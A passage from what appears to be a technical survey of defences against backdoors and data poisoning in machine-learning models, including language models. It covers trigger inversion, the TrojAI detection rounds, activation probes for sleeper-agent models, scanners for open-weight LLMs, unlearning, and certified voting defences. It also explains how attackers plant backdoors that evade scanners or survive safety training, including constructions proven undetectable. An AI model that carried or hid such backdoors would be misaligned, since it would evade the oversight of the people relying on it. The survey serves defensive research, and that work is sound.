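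Large models are also harder to check. Reese and colleagues think this is because an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, especially in a large network with an easy task. But they warn that other differences between the models may explain part of the effect.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. The classic version is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. It assumes that a backdoor makes misclassification possible with a much smaller change to the input. For example, making a digit classifier label any digit as a 5 should require a large change to the image, but if the classifier has a backdoor, changing one pixel may be enough.

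For each label t, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that gives every clean image that label. A mask m marks which pixels to replace, with a value between 0 and 1 for each, and a pattern Δ gives the replacements. The altered image is

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and the search minimises

Σₓ L(F(A(x, m, Δ)), t) + λ‖m‖₁

over m and Δ. The first term is small when the network F labels the altered images as t. In the second, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The computer solves this in the same way as it trains a network, except that it adjusts the mask and pattern and leaves the network's parameters alone.

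The result is one mask size for each label. To decide whether any of them is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse calculates an anomaly index:

index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

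Suppose (again with made-up numbers) that nine labels need masks of 44 to 60 pixels, but label 5 needs only 3. If the median is 51 and the MAD is 4.5, the index for label 5 is

48 / (1.4826 × 4.5) ≈ 7.2

which is far above the cut-off. The cut-off itself is not very strict. If the mask sizes of a clean network were independent and followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would fall this far below the median by chance. A clean network with ten labels would then have about a 20% chance of a false alarm.

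The search works only if the defender has some clean images and full access to the network, and if the trigger is small and always the same. A photo filter used as a trigger would need a large mask because it changes every pixel slightly. If the trigger works only on one digit, the defender has to search all 90 pairs of digits instead of ten labels. Object detectors, which find and label many things in one picture, have many more combinations to search. Neural Cleanse and similar scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model in one TrojAI round, where the limit was ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early.

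Text is harder to search than images because a computer can't adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel. The Purdue team's PICCOLO method replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and gradually adjusts those probabilities. On 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them backdoored, its ROC-AUC was around 0.9.

With a language model that writes free text, the defender doesn't know the attacker's intended output either. The same team's BAIT method looks for this output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model continues with the same sentence whatever the prompt. A backdoored model often does so even without the trigger, because training has linked each word of the attacker's sentence to the one before it. On 125 language models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98,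 compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task.

BAIT works only if the attacker's output is a fixed piece of text. A model trained to insert security flaws into its code might do so differently each time. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that trigger inversion can't work on poisoning that has no trigger.

### Results by field

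The table shows ROC-AUC figures from the last eight detection rounds for one team's weight statistics and for the best method Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion. Different teams produced the two sets of figures, so small differences mean little.

| Models tested | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| PDF malware detectors | 0.99 | not listed |
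| Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | not listed |
| Game-playing agents, second round | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models | not listed | 1.00 |

Some of the methods in the last column don't reconstruct a trigger. The method for game-playing agents measures how strongly an agent's decisions respond to small changes in what it sees. The agent has to avoid lava in these games, and a backdoored agent shows less sign of treating the lava as a hazard.

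Most of the scores are high, but neither approach did well on network traffic, where a missed backdoor could let an intruder's commands through. The weight-statistics team also noted that its detector sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence.

### Detectors that work only where they trained

A method that works on images often fails on text, and the TrojAI teams had to work hard to adapt their detectors to each new field. Detectors also had trouble within a single field. In one object-detection round, all the models used the same dataset and one of two network designs, and the team that classified weights directly had a ROC-AUC of 0.96. In the next round, which used several datasets and three designs, the same method scored 0.52.

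TrojAI's evaluators tested this more systematically by taking detectors built for three image-classification rounds and running each on the models from the other rounds. One team's detectors did well in the round they were built for and badly in the other two. Another team's detectors became more general as the team saw more kinds of model, and its entries for the last of the three rounds also did well on models from the first.

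According to Reese and colleagues, many detectors worked well on new network designs and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and the number of passes through the data. A buyer often doesn't know these settings, so it can't tell whether a detector's published score applies to the model it has bought.

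The method for game-playing agents was an exception, scoring 0.99 in one set of game layouts and 0.98 in a new set without any adjustment. BAIT was another, keeping its perfect score when the evaluators revised the language-model round. Both methods look for the backdoor's effect on the model's behaviour, which may carry over better than a pattern in the weights.

### Natural backdoors and false alarms

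Natural backdoors, such as the one created by the repeated birthday-cake pictures, can make a detector flag a model that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues imagine a program that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Many schools in its training data have a football pitch, so it learns to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. An army that knew this could hide a base by building a pitch next to it.

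Trigger inversion is prone to such false alarms because it finds any small change that alters the answer, whatever caused the weakness. It can even flag a change that should alter the answer, such as a short bar that turns a 1 into a 7. The Purdue team's Ex-Ray method checks for false alarms by comparing the internal features that a suspected trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If they largely match, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check made one older scanner 17 to 41% more accurate.

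The evaluators counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. These made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds. They had often undergone stronger adversarial training, in which developers train a model on slightly altered inputs to make it harder to fool. The evaluators did not establish that this training caused the errors, but if it did, some developers who take more care over security could have their clean models wrongly flagged more often.

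The evaluators then searched directly for natural backdoors, looking for small patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign. Excluding patches that reproduced a planted trigger, they had similar success with clean and backdoored models. None of the remaining patches that resembled TrojAI's triggers worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural backdoors did not seem to be distorting the programme's scores.

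The report's closing chapter is less reassuring and describes natural weaknesses as a frequent cause of false positives. The patch experiment doesn't settle this, because it used a round in which most detectors had wrongly flagged only one of the 108 clean models. Natural backdoors may matter more in the rounds with many false positives.

### Probes on internal activations

A linear probe checks a language model's activations for signs that a backdoor is active. The TrojAI evaluators built probes for 40 models from the language-model round, some of which had several backdoors. They ran prompts with and without the trigger through each model, recorded the activations at the last token, and averaged them separately for the two groups. If h(x) is the list of activations for prompt x, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages with and without an active backdoor, the probe's score is

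s(x) = h(x) · (μ₁ − μ₀)

A high score means that the activations resemble those of a triggered prompt.

The evaluators trained a separate probe after each layer and kept the best result for each backdoor. These scores had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Performance usually levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers, so information about the trigger is present in the early layers. The average was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. All these figures are slightly too high because the evaluators used the test results to pick the best layer.

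A probe requires little computation to run, since each score takes one multiplication and addition per activation. But the evaluators could train these probes only because they already knew the triggers, and a hospital that doesn't know the trigger couldn't build one. The ROC-AUC isn't comparable with the figures in the table, because it measures how well a probe separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones, rather than backdoored models from clean ones.

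Some probes may work without knowledge of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to misbehave under a hidden condition. Probes built from general pairs of contrasting prompts, with no information about that condition, detected the coming misbehaviour with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Such probes could be useful for monitoring a deployed model, but they would raise an alarm only after someone had used the trigger. Nobody knows whether the result would hold for a backdoor planted by an attacker rather than by researchers.

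Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many simpler features, have given mixed results. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, again with known triggers. The TrojAI evaluators tried the technique on a question-answering model but could not identify a feature for its backdoor.

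### Weaker backdoors and larger models

The perfect scores in TrojAI's language-model round apply only to strong backdoors, because the round included a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. A backdoor that works one time in five can still do harm if thousands of people use the model or an attacker can try the trigger repeatedly.

The evaluators therefore tested the four leading teams' detectors, which had all achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.0 in the original round, on 12 models whose backdoors had fallen short of the 95% requirement. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few to rank the detectors, but enough to show that a detector with a perfect score on strong backdoors can perform poorly on weaker ones.

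The detectors held up much better in an earlier question-answering round, though it isn't clear why. Most of that round's weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4, whereas the original round had required a score above 0.75, yet the median fall in the detectors' ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

TrojAI also did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, or models designed for extended reasoning or for acting as agents. The most capable language models of late 2026 are much larger and often work as agents, so TrojAI's detection rates may not apply to them. *ToxScreen* (2026) includes larger models in its benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models, which range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It tests whether a defender who has the model but not its training data can recover the trigger.

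### Scanners for open-weight language models

Several scanners for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appeared in 2026. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, February 2026) presented one of the most prominent. Language models tend to memorise parts of their training data, including poisoned examples, so the scanner has the model generate text, looks for phrases that keep recurring, and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output less random, as TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it* explains.

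The scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. At that rate, an organisation that scanned 1,000 clean models would wrongly flag about 200.

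The scanner needs the model's weights and its tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, so customers who only have online access to a model can't scan it. The scanner also doesn't repair the model. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the main option after a positive result is to discard the model.

The approach is weaker when the trigger is a subject or a style instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it if used as a prompt.

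Poison without an explicit trigger is even harder to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of a released trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models poisoned this way. The scanner flagged none of them, because it was searching for a trigger and they had none. Their median suspicion score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for clean models. The scanner did extract fragments of the biased content from all 18, so a person reading its output might have noticed the bias.

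Other scanners wrongly flag clean models. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner identified all three backdoored models in a small test but also marked all five clean ones as "suspicious". A buyer who accepted only models the scanner cleared would have rejected all eight.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model or training on a collection of labelled models. In tests on two small models, the method's top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained eight models to defeat the method, as an adaptive attacker would. The trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights of every model, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere, so the method no longer picked the right one. A defender who doesn't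 already know the trigger can't tell which part of the weights to trust.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If tiny variations in an image's pixels encode a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it works normally. A tester who can only submit images and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor. This construction works for any classifier, but someone who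 inspects the model might notice the check.

The second construction also withstands inspection, though the proof covers only particular kinds of training. In these, the first layer of the network consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can work out how to change an input slightly to get a different answer. Anyone who doesn't would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve in order to tell the two distributions apart. A buyer could therefore examine the network's design, all its weights and all its training data without finding the backdoor.

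In both cases the attacker is the trainer, who controls the model's code or the random numbers used in training. Someone who can only plant web pages or add images to a dataset controls neither. The proof is therefore a serious problem for a hospital that doesn't trust the company selling it a model, but it doesn't show that poisoned data alone can create an undetectable backdoor, which is the concern of a hospital that trusts the company but not the training data.

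Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, offers some reassurance about the data. He considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples and asks whether they could install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to reconstruct. The answer is no, because the model has to learn the rule from those examples. If S is the set of labelled examples and B checks whether the backdoor is active, then

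h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a way of learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally good copy. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails.

The proof doesn't cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs themselves around a secret. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs. An investigator might have these after an attack, but a hospital checking a newly downloaded model would not. Reese and colleagues concluded from the work of Goldwasser and colleagues that it may be possible to repair a model even when nobody can tell whether it has a backdoor.

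## Removing poison or limiting its effect

A developer who suspects poison can try to repair the model, or leave it unchanged and block the inputs that would trigger a backdoor. Most of these remedies require something the developer may not have, such as a full list of the poisoned examples or trusted data. Developers can also prepare before training by splitting the data among many models, which provably prevents a few poisoned examples from changing the combined answer, but training that many models is expensive.

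### Retraining without the suspect data

If a developer has found every poisoned example, deleting them all and retraining from scratch is certain to remove the poison's effect, because the new model is trained only on clean data. Retraining costs as much as the original training, and a hospital that bought a model without its training data can't do it.

Developers rarely find all the poisoned data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of missing some of it. They whitened a few pixels in the bottom right corner of 1% of the training images, gave those images a false label and trained a network. They then deleted some of the poisoned images and retrained. Even deleting 80% of them did not remove the poison's effect. In CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that left only 100 poisoned images.

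An attacker can make removal harder by planting more poison than the backdoor needs. If 250 documents are enough and the attacker plants 1,000, a developer who removes 700 of them and pays to retrain the model will still get a backdoored model, because 300 remain. Tracing methods can help find the poisoned documents. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes one that can work from a single input where the poison affected the model's output.

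### Fine-tuning and pruning

Fine-tuning on trusted data takes less computation than retraining and doesn't require knowing which examples are poisoned. But it requires clean data of the right kind, which Reese and colleagues note can be expensive in fields such as medical imaging. It also has a poor record against backdoors. The road-sign backdoor in BadNets survived retraining on clean Swedish signs, and in 2024 researchers at Anthropic reported that the backdoors in their "sleeper agents" survived standard safety training.

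Further training on clean data works better against poison that lowers overall accuracy than against targeted poison. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned 1,250 CIFAR-10 images, which cut a classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the clean images, with a tenth of the original computation, raised accuracy to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a network retrained without the poison. The same treatment usually failed against targeted poison, even when it kept accuracy high.

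The researchers suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples may move the parameters much further than ordinary ones, so undoing the change takes more steps than a small budget allows. The change may also lie in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, just as clean digits hardly affect how the digit classifier responds to a lit corner. They checked both ideas on simple linear models, so the explanation is tentative for large networks.

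One of the more drastic methods, SEAM, comes from a TrojAI team. It first trains the network on clean images with random labels until the network loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its normal task. It then retrains the network on that task with a small set of correctly labelled images. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

Pruning removes the units in a network that the backdoor depends on. The defender can find them by reconstructing the trigger, running it through the network and seeing which units respond. If the reconstruction is wrong, the defender removes the wrong units. Even if it is right, the network may also use some of those units to process ordinary inputs, and it performs worse on those inputs without them.

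### Unlearning chosen examples

Unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Researchers developed it largely to help companies comply with requests to delete personal data. The simplest version runs training in reverse. Normal training changes the parameters to reduce the loss on an example, and this version changes them to increase it:

Θ_new = Θ + η ∇L(poisoned examples)

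where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. Other versions weaken the parameters that matter most to the poisoned examples, or combine reverse training on the poison with normal training on the rest.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each one a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. None could remove every kind of poison. Reverse training weakened the effect of targeted poison on an image classifier but didn't work as well on GPT-2, a small language model. When used against the poison that lowered overall accuracy, reverse training reduced the classifier's accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

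The tests also showed that the usual check for unlearning can miss traces of the deleted examples. Auditors usually check whether someone could still tell that these examples had been in the training data, and most of the methods did well on this test. For a more sensitive test, the researchers added random noise to some images before training and recorded it. After unlearning, they measured whether the model's gradients still correlated with that noise. By this measure, none of the eight methods had fully removed the examples from the image classifier, so an auditor who relied on the usual test could have wrongly approved all of them.

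*MUBox* (2025) reports somewhat better results for simple backdoors. When the defender had identified all the poison, most of the methods tested neutralised a backdoor triggered by a small image patch, but several failed against false labels without a trigger.

In practice the list of poisoned examples is usually incomplete. Goel and colleagues found one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, that could remove a BadNets-style backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified. It failed completely when they had swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. Removing the backdoor also noticeably reduced overall accuracy. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, developed a version that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

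### Planting one backdoor to remove another

The most promising method since those tests requires neither the poisoned examples nor the attacker's trigger. The defender trains a harmless backdoor into the suspect model, using a trigger they choose, and then makes the model unlearn it. This often removes the attacker's backdoor too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) compares the procedure to vaccination. In *BackFlush* (2026), after a version of this procedure, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time and accuracy on clean inputs was about 99%.

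*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments on language models that act as agents. The defender first trained a new backdoor into the model, which erased about 56% of the original ones. Unlearning the new backdoor then removed almost all the rest. When a model contained up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36%. Unlearning one known backdoor then removed 52 of the 60 others.

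These results are much better than those of 2024, but the researchers could count the eight remaining backdoors only because they knew every trigger. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't tell whether the backdoor is among the 52 or the eight. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* acknowledges that attackers could also adapt by designing backdoors that change a model's activations in unusual ways, so that unlearning a typical backdoor doesn't affect them.

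### Rejecting or cleaning suspicious inputs

The defender can also leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs. Blurring an image, for instance, can destroy a trigger made of small, sharp details. Blurring needs little computation and no training data, but it would not do much against a trigger such as a photo filter that changes the colours of the whole picture.

Another option is to reject inputs that make the model behave oddly. In TrojAI, a team from the research institute SRI trained a second network to do this, using 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. The second network compares the activations for a new image with those for a set of clean reference images. It was 81% accurate with one reference image and 90% accurate with 300. Another version corrects the activations instead of rejecting the image. When its reference images came from a different field, attack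 success rose from 17.8% to 29.0% and accuracy on clean images fell from 97.2% to 90.2%.

A hospital would therefore need suitable clean scans and a collection of similar models, some of them backdoored. It would also need someone to read the scans that the filter rejects. If the filter wrongly rejected 5% of 1,000 scans a day, radiologists would have 50 extra scans to read.

### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

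TrojAI's evaluators scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × accuracy_after / accuracy_before

ASR is the attack success rate. The first factor is the share of the attack that the repair removed, and the second is the share of accuracy that it kept. A perfect repair scores 1. For clean models, which have no attack to remove, the evaluators set the first factor to 1.

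The table shows SRI's results in a round on image classifiers, with weight pruning for comparison.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

(The text of Reese and colleagues' report gives 0.94 for the last method.) Pruning damaged the clean models more than the backdoored ones, so pruning a model on suspicion alone is risky.

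Results for language models were much worse. The evaluators used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in place of accuracy. The best entry scored 0.52 and left an average attack success rate of 66%. That score overstates how well the method worked, because an untouched clean model scores 1. The leaderboard's averages imply that about three in seven of the models were clean, so changing nothing would have scored about 0.43. Another entry cut attack success to 40.5%, but its models then scored only 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options.

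Very different repairs can also receive the same fidelity score. A method that halves attack success without losing accuracy scores 0.5, although an attacker can still exploit the model. A method that removes the backdoor completely but halves accuracy also scores 0.5, although the model may then be useless.

Reese and colleagues concluded that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. The plant-and-remove experiments of 2026 have improved the odds of success, but they don't give developers a way to confirm that a particular model is clean.

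### Why a vote can guarantee an answer

Certified defences limit the effect of poison whether or not anyone finds it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method in which the developer splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each part and takes a vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, such as the sum of its pixel values. Adding a poisoned image therefore changes only one part and the model trained on it.

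Suppose that n_A models vote for the winning answer A and n_B for the runner-up B. The worst that one added example can do is make its model switch from A to B. A then loses a vote and B gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. After r poisoned examples, the lead is at least

(n_A − r) − (n_B + r) = n_A − n_B − 2r

and A still wins if this is above zero. A lead of more than 2r votes therefore protects against r poisoned examples. A lead of exactly 2r can end in a tie, so the result depends on how the system breaks ties.

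For example, if 800 of 1,000 digit classifiers label an image as a 1 and 150 label it as a 5, the lead is 650 votes, and adding up to 324 images to the training data cannot change the answer. The answer can withstand only about half as many altered images, because altering an image may move it to a different part of the training data, which affects two models.

The guarantee holds even if the training data isn't clean. If the data already contains 300 added images, removing them would also change at most 300 votes, so models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. The guarantee also covers inputs with a trigger, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this assumes the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. Natural backdoors, such as the birthday cake, break that assumption.

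### What the guarantee costs

Protecting against 250 poisoned examples requires a lead of about 500 votes, so the developer has to train at least 500 models. That number is enough only if all the models vote the same way. If 80% vote for the right answer and 10% for the runner-up, the lead is 70% of the votes and the developer needs about 715 models.

Each model also learns from much less data. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of images that could be added or removed with the method still guaranteeing a correct answer on half the test images.

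| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Images added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
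| German road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

A network can learn digits fairly well from 50 images, so a vote among such networks can protect against 250 poisoned examples while losing only a few percentage points of accuracy. An ordinary network trained on all the digits is more than 99% accurate. The method fails for photographs, because 1,000 networks trained on 50 images each are mostly wrong and voting doesn't correct enough of their errors. Computing time is less of a problem. Training all 1,200 digit networks takes between six and seven hours on one graphics processor, since each trains on so few images.

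For the same reason, the method can't be used to train a large language model from scratch. Splitting 260 billion tokens into 500 parts leaves 520 million tokens for each model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for one with 13 billion.

Protection reduces accuracy much less when the developer trusts the images and only the labels are in doubt. Every network can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and only the labels have to be split among the networks. With 1,000 networks, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and could guarantee its predictions for half the test images against 392 changed labels. It offers no guarantee against clean-label poisoning.

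### Better certificates

The proof assumes that one poisoned example can make a model give any answer the attacker wants, which is usually too pessimistic. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) gives an example from MNIST. With the training data split into 1,200 parts and 1% of it poisoned, an improved voting method could not guarantee its answer on any test image. But the best known attack on overall accuracy, with 3% of the data poisoned, reduced an ordinary network's accuracy only to about 90%. Backdoors need less poison than attacks on overall accuracy, so the proof may be less pessimistic about them.

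Researchers have since improved this voting method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the parts overlap, which strengthens the guarantee but requires more models. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading answers. Models that had voted for a third answer now count too, which usually widens the lead. The guarantee covered up to 4.8 percentage points more of the test images than with the overlapping method, and in some cases a version of *Run-Off Election* did better with about one thirty-second of the training computation.

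*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) goes further by calculating how many false labels it would take to change each model's vote. If it takes 30 for most models, a small group can withstand a large attack. On CIFAR-10, ten models withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 models did under the old assumption that one false label could change a model's vote. So a minimum of 500 models isn't always necessary, although this result covers only changed labels and mainly applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks.

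In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) achieved almost the same protection for language models as in the 250-example case. They split 50,000 examples of requests for software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool. The copies' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

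Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds. Running all 500 copies at once would remove the delay but require many times more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median protection fell to 163 examples.

All 500 copies also share the same base model, and the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Poisoned web pages in the base model's training data could affect every vote at once. But when the poison is in the fine-tuning data, voting can reduce attack success even beyond the guaranteed limit. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data, far more than the guarantee for their 20 models covered, and worst-case attack success fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the vote.

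### When nobody can verify the repair

An operator with a repaired model can measure its ordinary accuracy, but can't measure how often the attack still works without knowing the trigger. The operator then has to choose between withdrawing the model, having it retrained, and keeping it running with limits. In mature fields of engineering, a technical standard may set a threshold for acceptable risk. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that general-purpose AI has no such threshold, so the operator has to judge how much remaining risk to accept.

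Withdrawing a model makes most sense when a wrong answer could do serious harm before anyone noticed and there is something to fall back on. A hospital might return to having radiologists read every scan, though patients would wait longer. Going back to an older version of the model is safe only if that version didn't learn from the same poisoned data.

Retraining is a good choice when provenance records show where the poison came from. The developer can then delete everything from that source, including examples that look harmless, and avoid the problem Goel and colleagues found with incomplete deletion. If the source is unknown, retraining may reproduce the backdoor.

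For a model that stays in use, Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, including input filters and continuous monitoring for unusual behaviour. They also suggest setting suspicious inputs aside with a lightweight filter and examining them later with a slower method. The operator can also limit the damage, for instance by not letting an AI agent run programs it has downloaded. Such limits suit a model whose output someone checks before acting on it, like a coding assistant. They offer less protection with a malware detector that clears thousands of files an hour, because a file that the backdoor lets through looks like any other file the detector has approved.

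## Why defence results cannot be compared, and what a common test would need

An operator can't tell from published results which of these filters, scanners and repairs works best, because research teams test their defences on different data, against different attacks and with different measures. Abad and colleagues documented this problem in their review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. They then ran some of the defences under the same conditions and found that the ranking changed with the dataset, the network and the trigger.

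### What the 183 papers tested

The papers appeared at nine leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2018 and 2025. The evidence for over 73% of the defences came from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that the teams behind these defences used no other datasets. Only about 20% of the papers included ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

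The attacks were often easy too. Most teams tried one to five attacks, usually with visible triggers and false labels, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, with 67% doing so at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.

Only nine of the 183 papers reported how well hidden the attacks were. This matters because an attack can be hidden in one place and obvious in another. WaNet, for example, warps an image too slightly for a person to notice, but the poisoned images stand out in the network's features. A defence that examines features may do well against WaNet but badly against an attack whose poisoned images don't stand out in them.

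Many papers also left out figures that a buyer would need. At AI conferences, about 65% of papers reported attack success but only 48% reported accuracy on clean data. At security conferences, the figures were 80% and 39%. Only about 5% of all the papers gave a running time. Readers often can't tell whether a defence stopped the attack by making the network much less accurate on clean data, or how long the defence takes to run.

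Researchers still use easy tests. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) planted a BadNets-style backdoor in three simple classifiers, using MNIST and a similar collection of clothing pictures. The attack succeeded at least 96.7% of the time in all 18 set-ups. The study works as the small, reproducible baseline they intended for students and practitioners, but a test in which the attack almost always succeeds can't show which models are harder to poison.

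### The same defences under the same conditions

Abad and colleagues ran their own tests of 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers) against five attacks. They used four network designs, three datasets and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and left each defence on its default settings. The 2,798 runs that finished took more than 170 days of computing time.

NAD and PDB did best on the smaller datasets. NAD retrains the suspect network, guided by a second network fine-tuned on clean data, and PDB plants a protective backdoor during training. On MNIST, PDB kept accuracy at about 99% and attack success below 10%. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, NAD did slightly better overall. On the larger ImageNet-1K, however, NAD severely reduced the network's accuracy, and PDB failed completely.

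Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the data before training, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K. It cut attack success to 1% or less and kept accuracy between 66% and 80% on all four network designs. But on CIFAR-100, networks protected by Metasift were only about 12% accurate. A hospital that chose a defence by its CIFAR-100 results would have rejected Metasift, despite its success on the larger and more realistic dataset.

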